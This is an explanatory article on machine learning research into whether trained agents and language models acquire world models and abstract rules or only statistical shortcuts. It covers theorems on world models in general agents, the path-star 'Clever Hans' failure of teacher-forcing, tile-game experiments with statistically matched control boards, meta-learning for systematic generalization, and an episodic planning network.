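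Suppose the robot then enters a house whose doors have a faulty latch, so that they open on the first push, stick on the second, open on the third, and keep alternating. After the first push opens the door, the ideal learner gives the next push a 68% chance of success, but the door sticks. Its prediction returns to 50%, and the door opens. Each failure cancels the success before it, so the learner alternates between these two predictions forever. Its log loss is 2.64 bits per pair of pushes, which is worse than the 2 bits it would get by learning nothing and always predicting 50%. A person would probably notice the alternation within a few pushes.

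That is how the *ideal* learner would behave. A real network might do better or worse, because training scored its answers only on sequences like those from loose and stiff doors. Its designers could add faulty latches to the training houses, but then a faulty latch would no longer be a new kind of rule for the network. The same penalty also rewards the network for learning the statistical by-products that Kumar and colleagues warned about.

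### Why agents with many goals need a model

The Bayesian argument starts from how an agent trains, but theorists can also ignore training and ask what an agent must know if it already acts well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals in an environment must already encode a predictive model of it. This counts against some researchers' hope that model-free methods could produce general agents and so avoid the difficulty of modeling the world.

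Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer alternatives, so that completing any one sequence is enough. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Nobody expects an agent to reach every goal, because the environment may involve luck. Richens and colleagues therefore compare it with the best possible agent and require, for every goal g up to depth n,

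P(the agent reaches g) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent reaches g)

This is the regret bound, and δ is the largest share of achievable success that the agent may lose. From the choices of any agent that satisfies it, one can calculate an estimate T̂ of every transition probability T = T(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

√( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, the error in the probability estimated from an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 is at most about 0.075. If the agent has only a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9), the error is at most about 0.22 at that depth and about 0.02 at depth 10,001. An agent that keeps some chance of success over very long sequences must therefore encode accurate probabilities.

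The proof turns the agent's choices into bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and we want to recover that number from a robot that lives with the door. We give it an either-or goal:

- turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most* k times; or
- turn right now, then push it ten times and have it open *more than* k times.

The robot's first turn commits it to either "more than k" or "at most k". With k = 6, "more than 6" succeeds 65% of the time and "at most 6" succeeds 35% of the time, so the best robot turns right. With k = 7, the chances are 38% for "more than 7" and 62% for "at most 7", so it turns left. We ask about each k in turn, without the robot having to push the door, and the switch at 7 gives the estimate 7/10 = 0.7.

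A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best robot, so it cannot make the worse bet at 6 or 7. With δ = 0.4, it could bet on "more than 7" and switch at 8, which would give an estimate of 0.8. More pushes make the estimate finer, and repeating the procedure for other actions and places recovers the rest of the environment.

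### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The proof requires an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state and must not choose at random. It also needs to be good at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that the transition probabilities can't be inferred at all from the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

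The most demanding premise is that the agent is competent at every goal up to the given depth. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, and the conclusion may still hold if the agent fails at some goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n.

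Later proofs relax other premises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on average performance. Nayebi also explains that a partial view makes recovery harder because different hidden rules can produce identical observations, so good performance need not reveal which rules are true. Good performance does, however, require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that predict different outcomes.

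In this theorem, "encode" means only that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would qualify, even though an agent using it would do no planning. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Detecting a model in a network's internal activity requires different tests.

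The theorem also applies regardless of how the agent acquired its model. The agent could have learned it in ten minutes or over a million episodes, by a model-free or a model-based method, or a designer could have written it in. The theorem therefore allows model-free *training*, but it rules out an agent that becomes broadly competent by such training and ends up with no information about how its environment works.

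For an agent in a new environment, the largest gap is that the theorem covers new *goals* in a *fixed* environment. The robot bets on the door before its first push. If it has just entered an unfamiliar house, it cannot know whether the door opens on 70% of pushes or 20%, so it cannot satisfy the bound in both kinds of house. The theorem applies only after the robot has learned about the door, which people do quickly.

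Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent able to cope with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Imagine a robot in a house where a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. To pursue any goal in that house, the robot only needs to know that they do. If someone cuts the wire between them, it also needs to know which one was driving the other.

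### Remembering which environment this is

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study a situation closer to the robot's. Their agent could be in any of several environments and isn't told which. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does well in both must arrive there with a different memory in each.

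The agent chooses on the basis of its goal, what it sees and what it remembers. If all three are the same in two environments that require different choices, it must choose the same way in both and will be wrong in one. The theorem also limits how much the agent's memories in the two environments can overlap. Suppose that good routes always pass a certain fork, that a wrong turn there loses 0.5 units of reward, and that the agent falls short of the best possible result by 0.05. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, it can then take the wrong turn at most 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 10% of the time in each environment, so its memories can overlap by at most 20%.

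To illustrate this, Yamin and colleagues built a corridor that ends in a fork, with a goal in either the upper or lower arm. In some episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Guessing at the fork would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, because contradictory training often kept it from committing to either arm. An agent that could see its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88%. A memoryless agent that received a label for the environment always succeeded.

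When an agent first reaches the fork, it can't know whether the controls are swapped until it tries one and sees where it leads. The theorem compares the agent with the best agent *for that environment*, so it applies only where testing a control barely lowers the agent's performance. It also doesn't cover a third kind of environment that wasn't in training.

### A simple path that training fails to find

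These theorems describe what a successful agent must have learned, but training may never produce one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives an example using teacher-forcing, the standard way of training language models. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or, here, a number) at a time. In teacher-forcing, it learns to predict each token of a correct answer from the question *and all the earlier tokens of that answer*.

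Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central start. The input lists the links in scrambled order, followed by the start and the goal. For example:

5→20, 7→12, 31→9, 44→5, 7→44, 12→31; start 7, goal 20

The correct answer is 7, 44, 5, 20. An easy way to find it is to work backward from 20. The only link to 20 comes from 5, the only link to 5 comes from 44, and the only link to 44 comes from 7.

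Teacher-forcing lets the network avoid doing this. When it predicts the 5, its input already contains 7 and 44, so it can find the link that begins with 44 and copy the other end. The same lookup produces the 20. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its trainer.

The lookup fails only for the 44, because two links begin with 7. To choose between them, the network must work backward from the goal. But by now it predicts the later nodes perfectly, so they give it no more errors to learn from. It can learn only from whether it got the first node right, which gives no partial credit because a backward search with one faulty stage does no better than a guess. If there were five candidate operations for each stage, a search with four stages would have 625 possible combinations, and one with ten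 stages nearly ten million. Bachmann and Nagarajan support this account with experiments and an argument under stated assumptions, but do not claim to have formally proved that training must fail.

The researchers trained three kinds of network on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Almost all the networks fitted their training examples perfectly. On new graphs, they chose among the paths at random, so they were correct about 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. To check the explanation, the researchers put the networks on a randomly chosen path, and the networks followed it to its end nearly every time, whether or not the goal was there.

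This differs from a more familiar objection to language models, that small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A program that checks each step and backtracks could repair such errors, but it could not help these networks, which follow a path almost flawlessly without having learned which one to take.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. In the first, they trained the network to write the path backward from the goal, which makes finding each node a simple lookup. The second, "teacherless" training, replaces the earlier tokens of the answer with placeholders, so the network has nothing to copy from. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, a pre-trained language model from 2019.

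| Paths from the start | Nodes per path, with the start | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Training on reversed answers worked, which shows that the network could represent and learn a solution, but the researchers had to know which direction was easy. Teacherless training doesn't require that knowledge. Where it worked, the network learned the last nodes first, as if it had found the backward route itself. But teacherless training often made the task too hard to learn. Of the two smaller networks trained from scratch, one learned only the easiest graphs this way and the other learned none.

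Later papers have mostly kept the Clever Hans account but questioned the teacherless method as a remedy. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the account as a hypothesis and notes that the method did not work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) restates the account and adds that a wrong early choice can cause a cascade of errors when the model has to rely on its own output.

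None of this contradicts the earlier theorems or the Bayesian argument. The world-model theorem does not apply to a network that guesses the path, because such a network is not competent at reaching its goals. The Bayesian argument of Ortega and colleagues assumes that training finds the predictor with the lowest log-loss, which would predict the first node correctly every time. Ordinary next-token training minimizes the same loss, but here it does not find that predictor.

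The result covers networks that must answer immediately, and Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models. A reasoning model could write out the backward search first and then copy the path from it, so they suggest training on written intermediate steps. They worry more about tasks whose steps are hard for anyone to supply. For example, an author has to settle on a plot twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but the finished story presents those scenes first.

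## Experiments that separate rules from statistics

Bachmann and Nagarajan could tell that their networks had learned a shortcut because the networks failed on new graphs. A shortcut that keeps working on new examples is harder to detect. Suppose an agent practices on pictures in which the red tiles always form a straight line. On a new picture, it may find the remaining red tiles because it has learned that they form a line, or because it has learned that red tiles are often adjacent. Either habit would produce a decent score, so the score can't be used to tell which one the agent learned.

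In three linked studies, Kumar and colleagues tried to tell whether a player uses a rule or relies only on statistics. They gave people and agents one set of problems generated by a simple rule and a second set that had similar statistics but did not come from the rule. A player who uses the rule should find the first set easier, while one who relies only on the shared statistics should do about equally well on both.

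### A game of hidden patterns

The studies use versions of one game. The player sees a grid of covered tiles with a single red tile showing. Clicking a covered tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the game ends when the player has found every red tile. The aim is to uncover as few blue tiles as possible.

In the first study (2020), Kumar and colleagues used a grid of seven by seven tiles, on which the red tiles formed a chain, a tree or a loop. A small set of drawing rules, called a grammar, grew each pattern from one red tile:

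- For a chain, it added a red tile on each side of the first one, either horizontally or vertically, and then kept extending both ends along the same line.
- For a tree, it added two red tiles at right angles to each other, then grew two more from one of the new tiles, without ever filling a two-by-two block.
- For a loop, it filled a two-by-two block and then added another block touching it.

The grammar stopped with probability one half after each step, so a chain that does not reach the edge of the board has three tiles half the time and five tiles a quarter of the time. A player who realizes the pattern is a chain can follow it in both directions and ignore the rest of the board.

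### Making boards with the same statistics

Kumar and colleagues produced the control boards in four steps:

1. They took boards made by the grammar, covered one tile at a time, and trained a small network to predict its color from the other 48. The network was right about 99% of the time on these boards.
2. They started a new board by coloring every tile red or blue at random.
3. They covered one tile of the new board, had the network estimate the probability that it was red, and recolored it at random with that probability.
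4. They did the same for every other tile in random order. After 20 rounds, or 980 recolorings, they kept the result.

Statisticians call steps 2 to 4 Gibbs sampling. The finished boards look much like the grammar's boards, with similar numbers and clumps of red tiles, but many are not chains, trees or loops. Kumar and colleagues later named such controls "task metamers". In vision research, metamers are colors that look the same to people but consist of different mixtures of wavelengths.

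To check the match, the researchers compared simple statistics of the two sets. A three-by-three example shows why they needed more than the simplest ones. Here R is red and a dot is blue:

```
. R .        R . R
. R .        . . .
. R .        R . .
```

Both boards have three red tiles and six blue ones, and on each board 6 of the 12 pairs of neighboring tiles match in color. On the left board, the vertical pairs match and the horizontal pairs don't. On the right board, each red corner differs from its two neighbors, and the other six pairs are blue next to blue. Despite these equal counts, only the left board contains a red line.

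Kumar and colleagues also counted matching triples, each made up of a tile, its neighbor and its neighbor's neighbor. In the example, 3 of the 6 straight triples match on the left and 2 of 6 on the right. If triples that turn a corner count too, 3 of 22 match on the left and 9 of 22 on the right. This third-order statistic can therefore differ between boards even when the first two are the same. In the first study, none of the three statistics differed significantly between the grammar's boards and the controls.

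### People against a trained agent

Twenty-five people played the grammar's boards and another 25 played the control boards, all without practice. The agents were recurrent networks, which carry memory from one move to the next. Each agent trained on one kind of board for a million episodes of model-free reinforcement learning, then played new boards of that kind.

On the grammar's boards, people uncovered fewer blue tiles than on the control boards and improved more as they played. Among the control boards, they did better on those that happened to fit the grammar. The agents did better on the control boards than on the grammar's boards, and whether a control board fitted the grammar made no significant difference to their performance.

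People and agents also differed in how their success rates changed during a game. On the grammar's boards, people found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game than in the first, as we would expect if they used their early clicks to identify the shape and then followed it. The agents' success rate fell between halves on those boards but rose on the controls.

However, people beat the agents on both sets, so the agents might just have been poor players. Kumar and colleagues therefore replaced the network's first layer with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter to every part of the board, making it easier to relate nearby tiles. The new agent beat people on the controls but still lost to them on the grammar's boards (p < 0.0001 in both cases), so general weakness at the game can't explain its trouble with the grammar's boards.

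### Eight rules and four kinds of network

The first study mixed its three patterns together and tested few people. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with eight separate rules, each with its own controls. They tested 800 people, 50 for each set of boards. To adjust for some boards being easier than others, they scored every player against a simple program that clicks at random next to the red tiles it has found. The main agents were again recurrent networks, now with convolutional layers and two million episodes of training.

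Averaged over the eight rules, people did better on rule boards than on controls by about 1.0 standard deviations, t(798) = 13.8, p < 0.001. Agents showed the opposite pattern, doing better on controls by about 0.6 standard deviations, t(238) = 4.9, p < 0.001. The difference between the two patterns was very reliable, F(1, 1036) = 889.

On rule boards, people outperformed agents by about 1.4 standard deviations, t(518) = 13.2. On control boards, agents outperformed people by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not significant, t(518) = 0.95, p = 0.341. This result does not match the claim in the paper's introduction that the agents did significantly better than people on the controls.

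The results for individual rules explain much of this. In the table, "neither" means that the difference was not significant.

| Rule for the red tiles | People did better on | Agents did better on | Ahead on rule boards | Ahead on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: a 3 × 3 pattern appears twice | Rule boards | Controls | People | Agents |
| Symmetry: one half mirrors the other | Neither | Controls | Neither | Agents |
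| Rectangle | Rule boards | Rule boards | People | Agents |
| Connected: a single closed loop | Rule boards | Controls | People | Agents |
| Tree | Rule boards | Neither | Agents | Agents |
| Pyramid | Rule boards | Controls | People | Agents |
| Cross: two lines that intersect | Rule boards | Rule boards | Neither | People |
| Zigzag | Rule boards | Neither | People | Agents |

Agents beat people on seven of the eight sets of controls, but did so poorly on the cross controls that they had no overall lead. Kumar and colleagues write that people were ahead on seven of the eight kinds of rule board, but their table supports this for only five. The agents were significantly better on trees.

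The agents did better on the control boards on average, but the difference is clear for only four rules. On rectangles and crosses, they did better on the rule boards, as people did. People did not do measurably better on symmetric boards than on the controls, perhaps because symmetry is hard to notice when most of the board is covered.

The researchers then trained three other kinds of network for eight million episodes each. One was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Another, CoRelNet, represents a board by the similarities between its tiles. The third was the Episodic Planning Network, which Ritter and colleagues had built to store experiences and plan with them. All three did better on controls overall, with t(238) = 8.9 for transformers, 3.5 for CoRelNet and 5.1 for Episodic Planning Networks.

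These networks had exceptions too. All three added designs did better on the rule boards for closed loops, where the recurrent agent had done worse, and Episodic Planning Networks also did better on the rule boards for pyramids. Which rules a network handles well thus depends on its design, and no design here handled all of them as people did. The recurrent agent usually had the best scores, so more elaborate memory did not help in this game.

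### Teaching with descriptions and programs

If training on tasks generated from rules does not give an agent a human-like bias, another kind of training might. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried training agents on people's descriptions of patterns.

The researchers first had 272 people create the boards. Each participant saw four-by-four boards with one tile covered, and chose the color that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the resulting board with a different tile covered. This is Gibbs sampling with people in place of the network, and after many rounds it produces the patterns that people expect. The researchers then trained a network on these boards and used it to make controls in the usual way. People did better on the human-made boards, but ordinary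 agents did better on the controls, even though they had trained only on the human-made boards.

Next, the researchers collected written descriptions of the 500 most common human-made boards, with 9 to 12 people describing each. A language model converted every description into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. While an agent learned the game, it also had to predict these numbers for the board it was playing. Its training loss was

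L = L_game + c × L_description

where L_game is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_description is the average squared error of the prediction, and c sets how much the second task counts. The agent never read the descriptions, so they could affect its play only by changing its weights.

Other agents learned from programs. DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, had to draw each board by moving a pen with a few basic commands. In one condition, it could also save pieces of code it used repeatedly, such as one for drawing a U shape, and reuse them as new commands. The agents predicted the internal activity of the network that guides DreamCoder's search, rather than the text of the programs.

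Any extra task might help an agent learn, whatever its content. The researchers therefore compared these agents with several others:

| What the agent also had to predict | Where it then did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Controls (p < 0.0001) |
| The colors of the tiles | No significant difference (p = 0.252) |
| Automatic descriptions listing the row and column of each red tile | Controls (p = 0.0016) |
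| Descriptions written by people | Human-made boards (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with saved subroutines | Human-made boards (p < 0.0001) |

The automatic descriptions specify the board completely, so people's descriptions could not have helped by giving more information about where the tiles were. People's descriptions were usually shorter, and they used concepts such as lines, shapes and letters. The boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save subroutines. This suggests that people and DreamCoder had found some of the same useful concepts.

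The evidence for saved subroutines is less direct, because a significant result in one condition and a nonsignificant result in the other do not establish that the two conditions differ. In a further control, agents predicted the internal activity of an ordinary network that had learned to fill in covered tiles. These agents improved on both kinds of board, without the selective gain on human-made boards.

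Kumar and colleagues report significance levels rather than standardized effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much more human-like the agents became. Agents that learned from people's descriptions became more human-like partly by doing worse on the controls than agents without them (p = 0.021). Still, the experiment shows that a standard network can acquire a human-like preference without built-in concepts. The knowledge came from people, who had to describe hundreds of small boards, and the researchers note that collecting such descriptions becomes expensive in larger environments.

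### Are the controls really matched?

All three studies depend on the controls matching everything except the rule. A nonsignificant difference does not prove that two sets are the same. In the eight-rule study, the second- and third-order statistics differed for some comparisons involving pyramids and symmetry. In the study with descriptions, the human-made boards had 8.4 red tiles on average and the controls had 7.4. The statistics also cover only tiles that are close together, while the copy rule relates tiles that may be on opposite sides of the board.

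Another problem is that the controls reflect the tendencies of the network that generates them, as well as the statistics of the rule boards. The network was trained on finished boards with one tile covered, where the other tiles usually settle the answer. Gibbs sampling starts from random boards unlike any in that training, so the resulting controls depend on what the network predicts when the rule gives no answer. This might make them easy for an agent that is also a network. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this possibility in the journal version of the eight-rule study. In one result that fits it, agents trained on the zigzag controls also did well on the controls for all the other rules, as if the controls had a common style.

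Research on perception suggests that the bias may be less simple. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, researchers created images and sounds that a network responded to as it did to natural ones. People often could not recognize them, and other networks tended to struggle with them too, so some of these quirks were specific to individual networks. If the same is true of tile boards, agents would not necessarily find another network's boards easy. The comparison is loose, though, because the images and sounds matched a network's internal responses.

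Kumar and colleagues also tested agents on control boards after training them only on rule boards. For seven of the eight rules, an agent trained on all eight together did at least as well on the control boards as on the rule boards. An agent that relied on a rule should do worse on boards that break it, so this is good evidence that the agent did not rely on most of the rules. It is weaker evidence about what the agent used instead, because the control boards may be easier for networks.

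In a comparison that did not depend on the controls, the researchers took partly uncovered rule boards and compared the agent's next move with the moves of ten people. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue because its mirror image was already blue, while most people clicked a tile that had to be red. On a copy board, half the people clicked a tile that the rule guaranteed to be red, while the agent did not click near where the copy belonged. The researchers chose these examples from rules on which agents had done especially badly, so the examples show that agents sometimes ignored a rule, but not how often.

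The safest conclusion is that success on new boards of a familiar kind did not show that these agents had learned the rule behind them. Calling what they learned "statistics" is imprecise, because a rule also determines the statistics of its boards. It is more useful to distinguish one short description that is always right from a collection of tendencies that are usually right.

### A stream of tasks that taught systematic behavior

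Kumar and colleagues concluded from the first study that structured training tasks may not be enough, and that the network's design still matters. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the tasks and got a different result with a standard transformer.

They were responding to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", a property called systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a mind that combines symbols has this property because both sentences use the same parts. They thought a neural network, however, could learn one sentence without the other.

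Lake and Baroni tested systematicity with a made-up language whose sentences stand for rows of colored circles. For one participant, the words might work as follows:

- "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue.
- "fep" repeats the color before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" puts the color after it between two copies of the color before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
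- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

Participants saw only examples, not these explanations. They then had to interpret new combinations such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", for which the correct answer is blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and gave exactly the right answer to 80.7% of the new instructions.

The network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode, it received a few examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the right circles. "Dax" might mean "red" in one episode and "repeat a color" in the next, so the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the current episode's examples instead of remembering them from earlier ones.

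The trained network then took the same test as people, with its weights fixed. The network from the most systematic of ten training runs got every answer right when it gave its most probable response, and 82.4% right when it chose among responses according to their probabilities. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had deliberately trained it on such mistakes about as often as people made them, which makes the resemblance less impressive.

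A comparison on existing tests isolates the effect of the task stream, which was large for one kind of generalization. One test gives a network a single example of how to "jump", then asks it to carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training failed on 99.27% of the commands, while one trained on a stream of tasks in which word meanings kept changing failed on 0.22%.

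Changing the tasks may have helped Lake and Baroni's network more than Kumar and colleagues' rule-made tasks helped their agents because more changed between episodes. Most of the agents in the eight-rule study saw one rule throughout training, so it was useful to store in the weights any tendency that worked on many boards. In Lake and Baroni's training, the rules themselves kept changing, so stored tendencies about particular words did not help. Their network also learned from correct answers rather than rewards, and did not have to explore. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most.

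The method has clear limits. The network failed every time on one of the established tests when commands required longer outputs than those in training. It also failed on three types of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question is new. Episodes outside the training distribution remain a problem, as the theory of meta-learning predicts.

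Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found more failures. They point out that the main test used only three word functions in different forms, and that every training language had exactly four color words and three function words. Training could include repeating a color five times but not nine. When they tested the model on other languages, it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. These results conflict with the impression left by Lake and Baroni's best run, which also inferred some new rules.

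They also make a conceptual objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network *could* behave systematically, but asked why people always do, and a network that merely learns to give the right answers does not explain this. The explanation matters for a theory of the human mind, but the failures matter more for an agent in a new environment. Someone who has learned "repeat" should be able to go from eight repetitions to nine.

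Other researchers have extended the method to new material with some success. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) applies it to geometric changes on grids, such as moving or turning shapes. A small network trained this way handled new combinations of changes better than leading general-purpose language models of the time. But the grids had a fixed size, and there were few possible changes. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that meta-learning let a network apply rules to combinations of colors and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, the network also learned better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

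### From small networks to language models

Kumar and colleagues' main agents were small networks trained only on tile boards. Their failures alone are weak evidence about a large language model, which is trained on many descriptions of rectangles, mirror images and other shapes before it plays any game. The study with written descriptions gives a reason to expect a difference, because a small network's preferences changed after it learned to predict what people wrote. Finding out whether large models use rules requires testing them directly.

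In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task that psychologists had used with people. The learner sees sets of objects that differ in size, color and shape, and has to work out which are "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". After each set, the learner sees the right answers.

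The best earlier account of how people learn such rules came from Bayesian programs with built-in logical concepts such as "and", "or" and "not". Loo and colleagues found that language models matched people's behavior at least as well without having these concepts built in. The language models also made different predictions from the Bayesian programs about which rules a learner would infer. This is evidence that large pre-trained networks can learn hidden rules from examples in a partly human way. But the experiment did not include matched problems without a rule, so it doesn't settle whether the models represented the rules or relied on something else that usually gave the same answers.

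Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) test rules against surface statistics more directly in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that only reproduces statistical patterns in language. They asked five versions of language models to write in invented languages that break the usual patterns of English, and gave the models a description of each language but no sample output.

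One experiment tested whether models simply repeat unusual material from their instructions. Two prompts contained the same list of rare letter pairs. One asked for an ordinary English story, while the other explained that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical English story, 0.2% of letter pairs came from the list, compared with 57% in the new language. The figures were 0.6% and 71% for OLMo, and 2% and 63% for a version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning. Llama, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

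In another task, models had to translate sentences into a code that shared no characters with the prompt. Some produced exactly the right answer, which copying nearby text or continuing a familiar phrase could not easily explain. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that some abstraction of this kind exists, not that the models understand language as people do. None of the five models was a leading one by the time the study appeared.

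In these tasks, unlike in the tile game, the prompt states the rule. An agent in an unfamiliar environment usually has to discover rules from experience, and a model that can follow a stated rule may still fail to do that. Zimmerman and colleagues controlled for surface statistics but did not test discovery, which Loo and colleagues tested without matched controls.

A language model could play the tile game in text, on both rule boards and controls. The controls would need particular care because Kumar and colleagues made theirs with a network that predicts missing tiles from the rest of the board, a method adapted from language models that predict missing words. Using control boards from several kinds of generator would make it easier to tell whether a model was missing the rule or just benefiting from boards made by a similar learner.

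## Agents trained to explore, remember and plan in new environments

A player of the tile game never sees a board again after finishing it, so there is no reason to remember it. A household robot works in the same house every day and can use what it remembers from earlier chores. Ritter and colleagues call this kind of problem rapid task-solving in novel environments. The agent enters an environment it has never seen and has a fixed number of steps to complete as many tasks as it can, one after another. The problem would be ordinary meta-learning if each environment had only one goal.

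### A small game that needs memory and planning

Ritter and colleagues reduced the problem to a four-by-four grid of symbols, which they call the Memory&Planning Game. The agent sees only the symbol on its own square and the symbol it must reach, and isn't told the direction or distance between them. It can move one square left, right, up or down, or "collect", which earns a point if it is on the goal. A new goal then appears. The episode ends after 100 steps, and the next one starts with new symbols.

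During the first task, the agent can only search for the goal, preferably without visiting any square twice. With each move, it also learns which symbols are neighbors. After a few tasks, it should have learned enough about the grid to take the shortest path to any goal, even if it has never taken that path before.

Earlier agents learned to search but not to plan across tasks. At best, they did as well as a strategy of searching perfectly for each goal and then forgetting the whole grid. Some of these agents stored their past steps, but they used these records by adding the relevant ones together in a weighted sum and passing the sum through a small network. Ritter and colleagues suspected that this was too crude for planning. Finding a route requires linking separate facts, such as "the star is next to the moon" and "the moon is next to the tree", and a sum blurs them together.

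### How the Episodic Planning Network works

Their alternative, the Episodic Planning Network, keeps the memory but processes it differently:

1. After each step, it stores a record of what it saw before, what it did and what it sees now.
2. When it has to choose an action, it attaches the current goal to every record.
3. It applies self-attention, the operation on which transformers rely. Each record takes in information from all the others, in proportions that the network has learned to compute.
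4. It repeats step 3 several times with the same weights.
5. It adds its present position to every record, runs each record through a small network, and pools the results by keeping the largest value of each feature.
6. A final small network, the policy, turns the pooled result into a probability for each action.

If Bᵢ stands for the records after i rounds, steps 3 and 4 compute

Bᵢ₊₁ = f(Bᵢ + attention(Bᵢ))

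where f is a small network that stays the same in every round.

Until step 5, the network has the goal and the remembered links but not its own position. A useful thing to compute at that stage is how far every place is from the goal. Value iteration, a standard planning method, does this explicitly. It gives every place a value of zero and then repeatedly applies

V(place) = the largest, over possible moves, of [reward for the move + γ × V(next place)]

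where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards worth less.

Suppose the robot has walked from A through B to D on one errand, and from D through B and C to G on another. It is now at A and has to reach G. Entering G earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
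| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

From A, the robot goes to B. There it chooses C, worth 1, over D, worth 0.81, and from C it reaches G. It has combined parts of two errands into a route it had never taken. Each round of planning spreads value one link further from the goal. A planner that stopped after one round would have no basis for choosing a move at A, because B would still have a value of zero.

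Ritter and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm that rewarded it for reaching goals, without writing this rule into it. In the Memory&Planning Game, the network learned to search without revisiting squares and, after only a few tasks, to take the shortest path. It did almost as well as a hand-written program that searched the same way and planned perfectly. Comparing every record with every other takes a lot of computation as memory grows, but a version that needed less computation kept 92% of the performance.

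### Finding the way in an unfamiliar neighborhood

The researchers then replaced the symbols with Google Street View photographs. In each episode, the agent arrived in a neighborhood with five intersections and saw one photograph of its current view and another of its goal. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. The researchers left out the places between intersections, so a typical map had only 12 places. The agent had 200 steps to reach as many goals as it could.

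The Episodic Planning Network reached 28.7 goals per episode in a region it had never visited. Agents with a memory but no planning module reached at most 14.5, and an agent without such a memory reached 10.0. After 10 to 15 tasks, the network reached each goal in about the fewest possible steps. In the last third of an episode, when it had little left to explore, it scored 88% as much as a program that knew the map and always took the shortest path.

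The test region was the southeast of Paris, although Ritter and colleagues describe it as a held-out city, and the training regions included the other three quarters of Paris. The photographs may therefore have looked familiar, but the connections between places were new, and the agent had to discover them to do well.

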